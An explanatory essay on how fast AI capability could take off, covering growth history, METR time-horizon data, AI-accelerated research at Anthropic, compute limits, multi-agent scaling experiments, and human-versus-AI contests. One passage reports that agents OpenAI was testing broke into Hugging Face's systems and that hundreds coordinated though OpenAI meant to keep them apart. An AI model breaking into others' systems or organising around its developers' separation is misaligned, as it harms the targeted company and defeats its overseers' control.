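In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson made a forecast from economic history, without any assumptions about how AI works. He divided the past into periods of fairly steady growth. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. The move to farming therefore made growth about 280 times as fast, and the move to industry made it about 60 times as fast again. If a third change sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

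Two transitions are very little evidence that a third will come, and AI would not have to be its cause. The early figures are also rough guesses. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to assume that today's growth rate is fixed.

AI could also restore something like Kremer's loop between population and technology, which broke when people got richer and chose to have fewer children. Companies that earn more from AI can buy more chips and run more AI researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues include this loop alongside the software loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), but expect it to be slower because someone has to sell the products, raise the money and build the data centres.

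### What do the measurements of 2026 show?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. By May 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best systems, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

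METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If this continued, in about 20 months AI would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working year.

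However, the same update found much weaker performance on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to train AI this way to choose research directions, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

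Ramez Naam, a writer who follows AI forecasts, thinks the time-horizon chart is misleading for this reason. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's real-world horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. A few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but they are more direct evidence of how fast AI is improving at real work than benchmark results are.

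Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying effective compute by *e* (about 2.7) raises a score by about 6.5 points, so a tenfold increase adds about 15.

The same year of progress can therefore look very different depending on the unit:

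| Measure | Approximate change in a year |
|---|---|
| Effective compute | 10 times as much |
| Epoch's index, if effective compute grows tenfold | 15 points higher |
| METR's time horizon | 8 to 10 times as long |
| Number of equally capable AI researchers that developers could run | 25 times as many |

None of these means that AI becomes ten times as capable in a year. A system that completes a 40-hour task isn't ten times as clever as one that completes a four-hour task, and may just make fewer mistakes. Effective compute is an input to capability, like the hours a student studies. Forecasts need evidence to convert one of these units into another.

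### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies report that AI is speeding up their research, and Cunningham and colleagues list several of their claims. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its systems' research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for systems released in 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and heavy use of a tool shows only that people expect it to help.

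METR tried to measure the effect on progress directly by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its systems on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

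The result surprised some forecasters. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself. He also notes that Anthropic's estimates had been rising, from at least 1.5 times in one technical report to 1.7 in a later one. Part of the rise to 1.9, though, came from METR including systems that Anthropic hadn't yet released, rather than from new acceleration.

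METR's evidence is also hard for others to check. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence, and said publishing it could help other developers go faster. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest system made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave this very little weight. People answered without much thought, and making programmers 12 times as fast doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

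### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubled pace could be a single jump, like the sudden arrival of more researchers in Davidson and Houlden's model. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating even if human researchers and computing power stopped growing. They multiply three numbers:

1. *The return to research*, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so this is about 1.
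2. *The effect of better AI on research effort*, per point on Epoch's index. This is the number nobody has measured well.
3. *The effect of better algorithms on the index*, which is about 6.5.

The product has to exceed 1, so each additional point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate the second number, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. The researchers assumed that AI had added roughly nothing when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, 16 points earlier. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. An average of 15% a point would have required about a ninefold gain. They consider even the fourfold figure a likely overestimate, and conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

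That conclusion is sensitive to how fast the efficiency of algorithms grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But if companies' heavy use of AI is now making research effort grow faster, the threshold would be higher. METR's later study of Anthropic doesn't resolve the matter because it measured the pace of progress, not how much each gain adds to the next.

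The loop might also speed up growth only temporarily. Suppose training a system uses equal amounts of computing power for two processes, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient, which is another example of Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with parts of the work where results are easy to check. AI might then improve faster and faster at coding and mathematics without becoming much better at most other work.

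### Would AI researchers run out of computing power?

Ideas about AI usually need testing, and tests use chips. Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments a month and one in ten leads to an improvement. A million additional AI researchers could choose the experiments more carefully, but even if every experiment succeeded, progress would be only ten times as fast. (The numbers are made up.)

One reply is that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve, so developers can run more of them on the same chips. Forethought's summary of Eth and Davidson's report makes this argument, and also applies it to the months developers need to train each new system. In interviews, AI researchers also thought they would work only about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If they are right, having less computing power would slow progress considerably, but not proportionally.

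These replies may fail for the most important experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. Researchers can't fully test or use such improvements in small runs, so a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually run out of useful things to discover. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well researchers' work can replace computing power, but their findings were inconclusive. Davidson and Houlden assume an intermediate case, in which more thinking always helps but by less and less.

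### How much would the physical world slow things down?

More computing power requires factories, power stations and permission to build. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Outside AI, research often depends on steps that thinking can't speed up, such as running clinical trials or building a particle accelerator.

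MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow fields don't hold back all the others. Even with no progress in medicine, the world could make a century's worth of progress in a decade if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced fast enough. Researchers with vast amounts of AI help could also learn more from each experiment, reuse old data, and eventually have robots do the laboratory work.

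This is a good answer if the question is how much people learn in total, but it's less convincing for any particular goal. Ten years of extraordinary progress in mathematics wouldn't give a patient a drug that still had to go through trials, and it's hard to say how much mathematics would make up for not having the drug. The objection is also weaker for AI software than for most technology, since developers can test new software without building anything physical.

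### Can any of this last?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that AI may improve quickly but doubts that growth could keep accelerating for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, that ideas usually get harder to find, and that some bottleneck usually appears. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do, such as in chess ratings.

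Epoch's index fits that last claim, because each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same number of points. But a steady rise on one scale can be exponential on another, as it has been for METR's task lengths. A takeoff also doesn't need endless acceleration. In the first table, software with a ratio of 2 improves a thousandfold in 14 months, and a complete stop in the fifteenth would make little practical difference. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained acceleration is a strong assumption, and note that growth in natural systems usually follows an S-shaped curve. They don't think anyone knows where the curve would bend for AI research, which AI has only begun to automate.

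The AI researcher François Chollet questions whether a single AI system could improve itself. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that no human brain has ever designed something more intelligent than itself. Improvement comes instead from civilisation as a whole, through books, tools and institutions that accumulate over many lifetimes, and each brain contributes very little. In his view, this process has been under way for centuries without an intelligence explosion, and science has advanced at a roughly steady pace even though its resources have grown exponentially.

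Chollet is probably right that a clever system wouldn't get far on its own, but AI systems learn from much of what civilisation has written down, use its tools, and can work in large numbers. If civilisation is what improves itself, the speed of a takeoff depends on how much of civilisation's work AI can do. As long as researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, as METR found at Anthropic, people still make many of the decisions at human speed.

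## Do groups of AI systems meet the same limits?

If AI systems took over those decisions as well, the pace would depend on how well they work together. A laboratory with a million AI researchers would have to divide up problems, share results and settle disagreements, much as a human research field does. The AI researchers would avoid the limits on human groups that come from the brain, but they would still face those that come from the work itself.

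### Which limits would disappear?

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over people, all of which grow with computing power. The last column adds the human limit that each advantage eases.

| Advantage | What it allows | Human limit it eases |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Language models can already take in several books in seconds | People speak and read at a few dozen bits a second |
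| Faster processing | Better chips speed up thinking, and more chips let more of it happen at once | Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second |
| Larger working memory | A system can keep far more in view and memorise much of the internet | People can hold only a few things in mind |
| Independence from hardware | A system can move to a better computer | Knowledge disappears when its owner dies |
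| Exact copying | A copy starts with everything the original has learned | Every expert needs decades of training |
| Shared experience | Systems can replay each other's records or pool what they learned from them | People have to put what they know into words |

The ability to copy AI systems exactly probably matters most. The chip industry took four decades to expand its research effort 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company with AI systems capable of doing research could run 18 times as many within hours if it reassigned chips from other jobs, or within weeks if it had to install new ones.

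*How Smart Are Humans?*, an online post, suggests that AI might end up only somewhat cleverer than people, because much of our lead over other animals may come from language, which a species can gain only once. A commenter replied that the importance of language is instead a reason to expect a larger gap, because AI could share knowledge far better than language allows. Teachers rarely bring a student to the level of an exceptional expert, but a copy of the expert would start at that level. If two minds could merge, they wouldn't need to explain anything to each other.

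Developers routinely copy AI systems, but merging them is still mostly speculative. Averaging the internal settings of models fine-tuned from the same starting model sometimes combines their skills, but this usually fails for models trained separately.

Faster communication could also change how organisations work. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of managers and lose less information between them. For now, though, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser) mostly send each other ordinary text. An agent that has read a hundred documents has to summarise them for the others, and it may leave out something important for the same reasons a junior manager would.

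Sharing complete records instead of summaries would help, but even complete records can leave things out. Hospital records might show which patients a doctor sent home but not what she noticed about them. A system that learned from the records could copy her decisions and miss the reasons for them.

Finally, AI could think much faster than people. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a figure of 10,000 times as fast. Transistors can switch a billion times a second. Even if it took 1,000 switches in a row to match one signal from a neuron, transistors could do the equivalent of a million signals a second, compared with a neuron's 100. At that speed, a year of human thought would take about 53 minutes. The figure is a claim about what physics allows and doesn't show how fast any particular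 AI system will run.

Faster thinking eases the rate limit but doesn't remove it. If thinking takes nine-tenths of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the rest, Amdahl's law implies that speeding up the thinking could make the project at most ten times as fast.

### Does adding agents help?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most careful comparisons of AI agents working alone and in teams. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work, using four types of team. In the first type, the agents never communicated and the system joined their answers. In the second, a central agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined debate with a central agent.

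On average, teams did no better than single agents (the difference was −0.3%), but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a centrally run team 63%. The work was easy to divide, because one agent could read a company's official filings while others looked at news and operations. In planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time and the teams 17% to 35%.

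One of the Minecraft tasks was to make a wall out of a type of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. A centrally run team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies. Looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could see the supplies, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This finding held up best under statistical checks. It suggests that better AI may need less teamwork on any given task, although people will presumably give better AI harder tasks.

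The teams and the single agents had the same total budget for thinking, so the experiment tests whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of thinking among several agents. During a takeoff, developers could add computing power along with the agents. Kim and colleagues' results don't show that a larger team with a larger budget would fail, but they do show how much of the budget coordination can use up. In their data, doubling the size of a team roughly tripled the number of steps it took.

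Later experiments used larger groups. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested up to eight copies of one model on academic questions. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied groups whose agents lost nothing by helping each other. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), teams built web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) used the largest groups.

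| Study | Agents | Work | What happened as the group grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* | 1 to 8 | Algebra and formal logic | Accuracy fell by about 27% with Llama 3.1 70B |
| Kim and colleagues | 1 to 9 | Tasks with several steps | Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with 7 agents |
| *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* | 10 to 20 | Cooperation at no cost | Efficiency fell from 95% to 30% with GPT-5-mini, and from 45% to 18% with o3 |
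| Wu and colleagues | 1 to 32 | Web applications | Text processed per agent was lowest at about 8 agents |
| Dochkina | 64 to 256 | Simple professional tasks | Quality stayed the same |

The studies that found a best size of seven or eight measured different things, so their similar results don't establish a rule. Wu and colleagues counted how much text each agent processed, which is a measure of computing use. An agent that did nothing would bring the average down, so a low figure doesn't mean a team achieved more.

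Dochkina found that quality didn't fall even with 256 agents, which sounds more encouraging. However, the tasks had only three to five steps, and groups of 64 already scored 0.96 out of 1 according to the AI system that graded them, so larger groups had almost no room to improve. About 45% of the agents in the largest group sensibly chose not to take part, so far fewer than 256 did the work.

Dochkina also found that groups did best on harder tasks when agents took turns, saw the finished work of everyone before them and chose their own roles. With 16 agents, this scored 14% higher than having one agent assign the roles. But each agent has to wait for the one before, so a group of 256 would lose most of the speed it gained from its size.

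Wu and colleagues tried an arrangement close to Brooks's "surgical team", with one coordinator and several specialists that rarely communicate with each other directly. Its work was similar in quality and cost to that of other arrangements, but took longer.

These experiments are weak evidence about the upper limit for groups of AI systems. Most of them used models that are no longer among the best and that developers had probably not trained much to work in groups. The fall in efficiency in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* may be mainly due to a lack of practice at cooperating, which training could fix. Training seems less likely to make a large group useful for a task that can't be divided.

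### Why can thirty copies be worth little more than one?

Copies of an AI system have had the same training, so they are likely to share even more of their mistakes than people do. By the averaging formula, shared mistakes limit how much a group can gain from adding members.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured the "effective" number of agents in groups of up to 30. This is the number of fully independent agents that would provide as much information as the group. If the agents have a correlation of ρ, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, even a million agents would provide no more information than two independent ones.

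Copies of one small model gave nearly the same answers to 724 hard multiple-choice questions, from subjects such as college physics and formal logic, before they had communicated. After a debate, their answers were about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents, however many copies took part. On word problems with numerical answers, the agents disagreed more at first. When thirty agents only reconsidered their own answers, the results were about as varied as those of six independent agents. When they saw each other's answers, the equivalent number fell to 1.8, because they tended to adopt the most popular answer.

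Thirty agents that all give the right answer would gain nothing by disagreeing, so variety is not valuable in itself. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also looked at whether agents were right and wrong on the same questions, and found a firm limit there too.

Debate improved the agents' answers, but mostly because it made them reconsider their own work. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this by showing agents answers to unrelated questions instead of other agents' answers. On the word problems, these agents improved about as much as when they just reconsidered their own work. Across the experiments, reconsidering alone raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy after real debate was within 3 points of accuracy after reconsidering alone. If this holds for better models (most of these were small), a company might gain as much by giving one agent more time as by adding identical agents.

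Mixing models from different developers was the only change that raised the ceiling, but it can mean replacing good agents with worse ones. When Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research, those with a central agent scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they picked wrong answers at random on questions with four options, they would match a third of the time. Errors were especially similar among the larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also reported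 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. One plausible reason is that developers train them on much of the same text.

Shared blind spots could be a serious problem for AI groups that check their own work. A thousand copies of a model with the same blind spot can review a proof and all miss the same error. But once somebody finds the error, developers can correct every copy at once, whereas a human profession may take a generation to give up a mistaken idea.

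Perfect copying also removes a source of new ideas. In Henrich's model of net-makers, skills improve only because a few imperfect copies turn out better than the original. Exact copies would preserve the teacher's skill but never accidentally improve on it. AI groups would need another source of variety, such as giving each copy different instructions or different work to learn from. Both are easy to do, but nobody knows how much variety they can produce. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a group of copies can achieve more together than the same copies working in parallel.

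### What have large groups of agents done in practice?

The 500,000-line program that Genewein and colleagues give as an example of recent AI work is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript code. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 50 AI workflows in parallel to translate it into another programming language in 11 days.

Translating a program is close to ideal work for a large group, because the original specifies what the new version has to do, different agents can translate different files, and automatic tests show whether the result works. The parts still had to fit together at the end, so 50 workflows presumably didn't make the job 50 times as fast. A speedup that large would mean that a single workflow would have needed 550 days. Designing a new program of the same size would be harder to divide, since many decisions would depend on earlier ones.

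The second case is more worrying. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that hundreds of them had coordinated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. This is good evidence that large numbers of agents can organise themselves without a human manager, but weaker evidence that their numbers made them more capable, because we don't know what ten agents would have achieved.

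### Is experience the real limit?

A more general objection is that intelligence, whether human or artificial, depends mostly on what others have already discovered. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that draws on Henrich's work, argues that nearly everything clever people do is copied. Many Arctic explorers starved where the Inuit lived comfortably because the explorers didn't know how to hunt the local animals or build igloos, and a few lessons would have helped them more than greater intelligence.

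The essay argues that AI has the same problem. AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience at Go within days, but it could play an unlimited number of games against itself. Nobody can simulate the whole world as accurately as a game of Go, so an AI system would have to learn most things by trial and error in the real world. Beyond some point, extra intelligence would add less than extra data. To illustrate this, the essay asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years.

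The papers would be the better choice for most purposes. But someone has to write them, and how long that takes depends partly on how many researchers there are and how well they think. The essay accepts that AI systems are easy to duplicate and that many of them could develop a culture of their own. Its argument is therefore much stronger against a single brilliant AI system than against a million ordinary ones.

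Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that AI developers will run out of good text to train on. Simply training models on their own output can make them worse. A better method is to let a system work on a problem for a long time, keep its best answers, and train the next system to produce similar answers straight away. This works well where the best answers can be reliably identified, as in games and much of mathematics. It is much less reliable for questions such as which business strategy will succeed.

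They also consider whether AI trained on human ideas can come up with new ones. It seems very unlikely that a model trained on an equally large amount of text from before Isaac Newton would have worked out general relativity. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence suggests a reason AI might be worse at this than people. People communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know into simple concepts, but a system that can exchange vast amounts of data may never need to.

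No one alive before Newton could have worked out general relativity either, so the Newton example is less damaging than it first appears. The theory took more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements by many people. The relevant question is how quickly a large group of AI systems could go through a similar process. Genewein and colleagues think AI culture could eventually develop much faster than ours, because AI systems can pass on what they learn without having to put it into speech. But they add that any new idea about the physical world would still need testing, which can go only as fast as the physical processes involved.

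How much faster AI could accumulate knowledge therefore depends on the subject. Suppose 1,000 copies of a system each spend 1,000 hours on different programming problems and pool what they learn. Every copy could then draw on a million hours of experience, more than ten times what a person gets in a 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year. But if all 1,000 copies need the result of the same three-year drug trial, they will have to wait three years, just as people would. They could learn more in that time by running many different trials, if there were enough laboratories and patients.

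## How soon could AI pass the best that humans could do together?

People and AI systems may have to wait for the same drug trials, but they could do very different amounts of other research in the meantime. Research effort is therefore a useful unit for comparing them. Suppose the human ceiling is *H* times today's research effort, AI starts level with today's humanity, and AI's effort grows *g*-fold a year. After *t* years, AI does *g*^*t* times as much research as people do today. It reaches the ceiling when *g*^*t* = *H*, so

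*t* = ln *H* / ln *g*

The table gives the number of years for some illustrative values.

| Human ceiling, relative to today | AI effort grows 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 100 times | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 1,000 times | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3 |

At a given growth rate, multiplying the ceiling by ten adds the same number of years, however high it already is. At tenfold annual growth, a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 10 delays AI by only two years. The growth rate matters much more. AI takes one year to pass a ceiling of 10 at tenfold annual growth, but 5.7 years at 1.5-fold growth. For AI to take 5.7 years at tenfold growth, people would have to be capable of almost 500,000 times today's effort.

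The three growth rates roughly match Genewein and colleagues' estimates for computing power per dollar (1.5), the efficiency of algorithms (3), and effective compute as a whole (10). But AI's research effort could grow more slowly than effective compute. More advanced systems may each need much more computing power, and developers may use a lot of it for other things, such as simulations that generate training data.

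The rough estimate was that unenhanced people could reach 30 times today's effort, with a range from 2 to 240 times. If AI's effort tripled each year, it would reach 30 times in 3.1 years, with a range from about eight months to five years. Even if Phil Goetz were right that science could be a million times as productive, AI would need less than 13 years to reach that level.

### How much do the assumptions matter?

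The next table starts from a ceiling of 30 and threefold growth, and changes one assumption at a time. These are also illustrations.

| Change | Years until AI reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 |
| AI starts with 1% of today's human effort | 7.3 |
| Extra effort helps AI less than people (λ of 0.4 for AI, 0.75 for people) | 5.8 |
| AI's effort levels off at 1,000 times today's human effort | 3.1 |
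| AI's effort levels off at 40 times | 4.3 |
| AI's effort levels off at 25 times | Never |
| AI's effort grows by only 10% a year | 36 |

*Starting below parity.* The second row assumes that AI falls short only because there are too few copies of it. It would be a more serious problem if AI couldn't do some part of research at all. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at today's pace, research could go at most ten times as fast as it does now, by Amdahl's law. Thirty times as much human effort would make research 4 to 13 times as fast, depending on λ, so AI might never pass the ceiling.

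*Turning effort into results.* If λ is the same for AI and people, it doesn't affect the crossing time. If it differs, the crossing time is multiplied by the human λ divided by AI's. AI's could be lower, because copies with the same blind spots tend to repeat each other's failures. But AI can also add effort by thinking faster, which doesn't cause duplication. With a λ of 0.4, AI that started level with today's humanity could match what humanity would achieve with thirty times the effort by thinking roughly four times as fast, as long as it didn't have to wait for experiments.

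The rows for levelling off assume an S-shaped curve. A stall below the ceiling would keep AI from passing it, while a stall far above the ceiling would make almost no difference. A high ceiling would help people most if growth stalls, because growth is more likely to stall before AI reaches 1,000 times today's effort than before it reaches 10 times.

People would also need decades to reach their ceiling, so in a short takeoff AI only has to pass the short-run ceiling, which was 1.7 to 8 times today's effort in the earlier illustration. If AI grew tenfold a year, that would take 3 to 11 months, and people would hardly have begun to reorganise. At 1.5-fold growth a year, it would take one to five years, which is enough time for a determined effort to make some progress.

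Under most of these assumptions, AI passes the human ceiling within ten years of matching today's humanity. That would change if AI's growth stalled early, if it slowed to roughly the 4% a year at which human research effort grows, or if people remained necessary for an important part of the work. A higher estimate of human potential would change the result only if it were many orders of magnitude higher.

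These calculations measure only the amount of research. AI could do far more research than humanity and still miss an idea that a person would have had. The calculations also start from the point when AI matches today's humanity, and don't estimate when that will be. Contests between AI and human groups give some evidence on both points, although those groups are tiny compared with a research field.

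### Eight teams of mathematicians

In 2025 about forty people competed against OpenAI's o4-mini in a mathematics competition at MIT. The problems came from FrontierMath, a benchmark that ranges from difficult undergraduate questions to ones that challenge Fields Medal winners. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the participants were exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams of four or five. The teams had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could use the internet, but not generative AI.

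The average team solved 19% of the problems, and o4-mini solved 22%. The problems that at least one team solved made up 35% of the total and included every problem that o4-mini got right.

The combined score favors the humans because they had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. But the format also put them at a disadvantage, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects, and people would probably have gained more than the model from extra time. Epoch AI thought a fair human score on these problems was between 20% and 30%.

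The combined score also shows how little the extra teams added. If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight of them would have solved about 81%. They solved only 35% because they tended to fail on the same problems. More teams of the same kind might not have helped much, though a team with the right specialist might have.

AI has improved so much since then that today's best systems would very probably beat the eight teams' combined score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4, a set of problems harder than any in the competition. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached about 88%, according to Digital Applied (2026). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the benchmark in between, after finding errors in 42% of the original problems. Some of the competition's problems may have had errors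 too. By September GPT-6 Astra led on maths benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

Problems with a known answer are easier to train for than open research. First Proof, a competition for AI systems, uses research problems, and Nature reports that none of the four competing systems could solve three of them. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician who worked on one of the systems, said some attempts were missing a "critical and unexpected idea" found in the human solution.

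### Forecasters against bots

The closest contests between groups are in forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with the ten best AI forecasting programs ("bots"). It chooses the bots by their results on other questions and hides the Pros' forecasts from them. It combines each side's forecasts, for example by taking the median probability on yes-or-no questions.

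*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score in each tournament. A score of zero would mean the bots and the Pros did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
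| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots have almost caught up with the Pros, and in 2026 the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

The bots depended on teamwork more than this suggests. Nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while most teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because Metaculus could enlarge them only by adding weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

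On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth. The winning AI was competing against individual people, not their combined forecast. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournament placings to exhibition results.

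The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record). In July 2026 its post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it extrapolated how they would have done on newer questions.

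Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but its objection is a good one, because the Good Judgment Project found that forecasters were more accurate in teams. The median forecast of people who worked alone is therefore probably much less accurate than what the same people could produce together.

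Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which combines the views of many people. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters hadn't either. On those questions, an AI system could match the best humans just by staying close to the market price.

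AI may also be weaker at the forecasts that matter most for planning, such as how a new law would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). Experts thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on them, but nobody had good recent measurements.

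### Open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on something closer to real research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that weren't yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and chips for experiments. The two papers' authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

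They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and run hundreds of experiments with almost no help. They began with ideas similar to the authors' own, but gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

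The agents could also ask other AI tools to review their drafts, and these reviews found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. In response, the agents mostly added caveats to their claims when they should have started again. A human research group might do the same, but someone in it would usually say that the whole approach was wrong.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they had themselves spent months on the questions. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers failed in much the same way, but developers have since released stronger systems. TheZvi's *AI #197* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. If the weakness in judgement persists, AI can't yet start from parity in the crossing-time formula, even with a million more copies.

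### Can people raise their ceiling by using AI?

The estimate of 30 leaves out modern AI. If people are allowed to use it, their upper limit rises whenever AI improves. A group with an AI system should never do worse than the system alone, since the group could accept whatever the system suggests.

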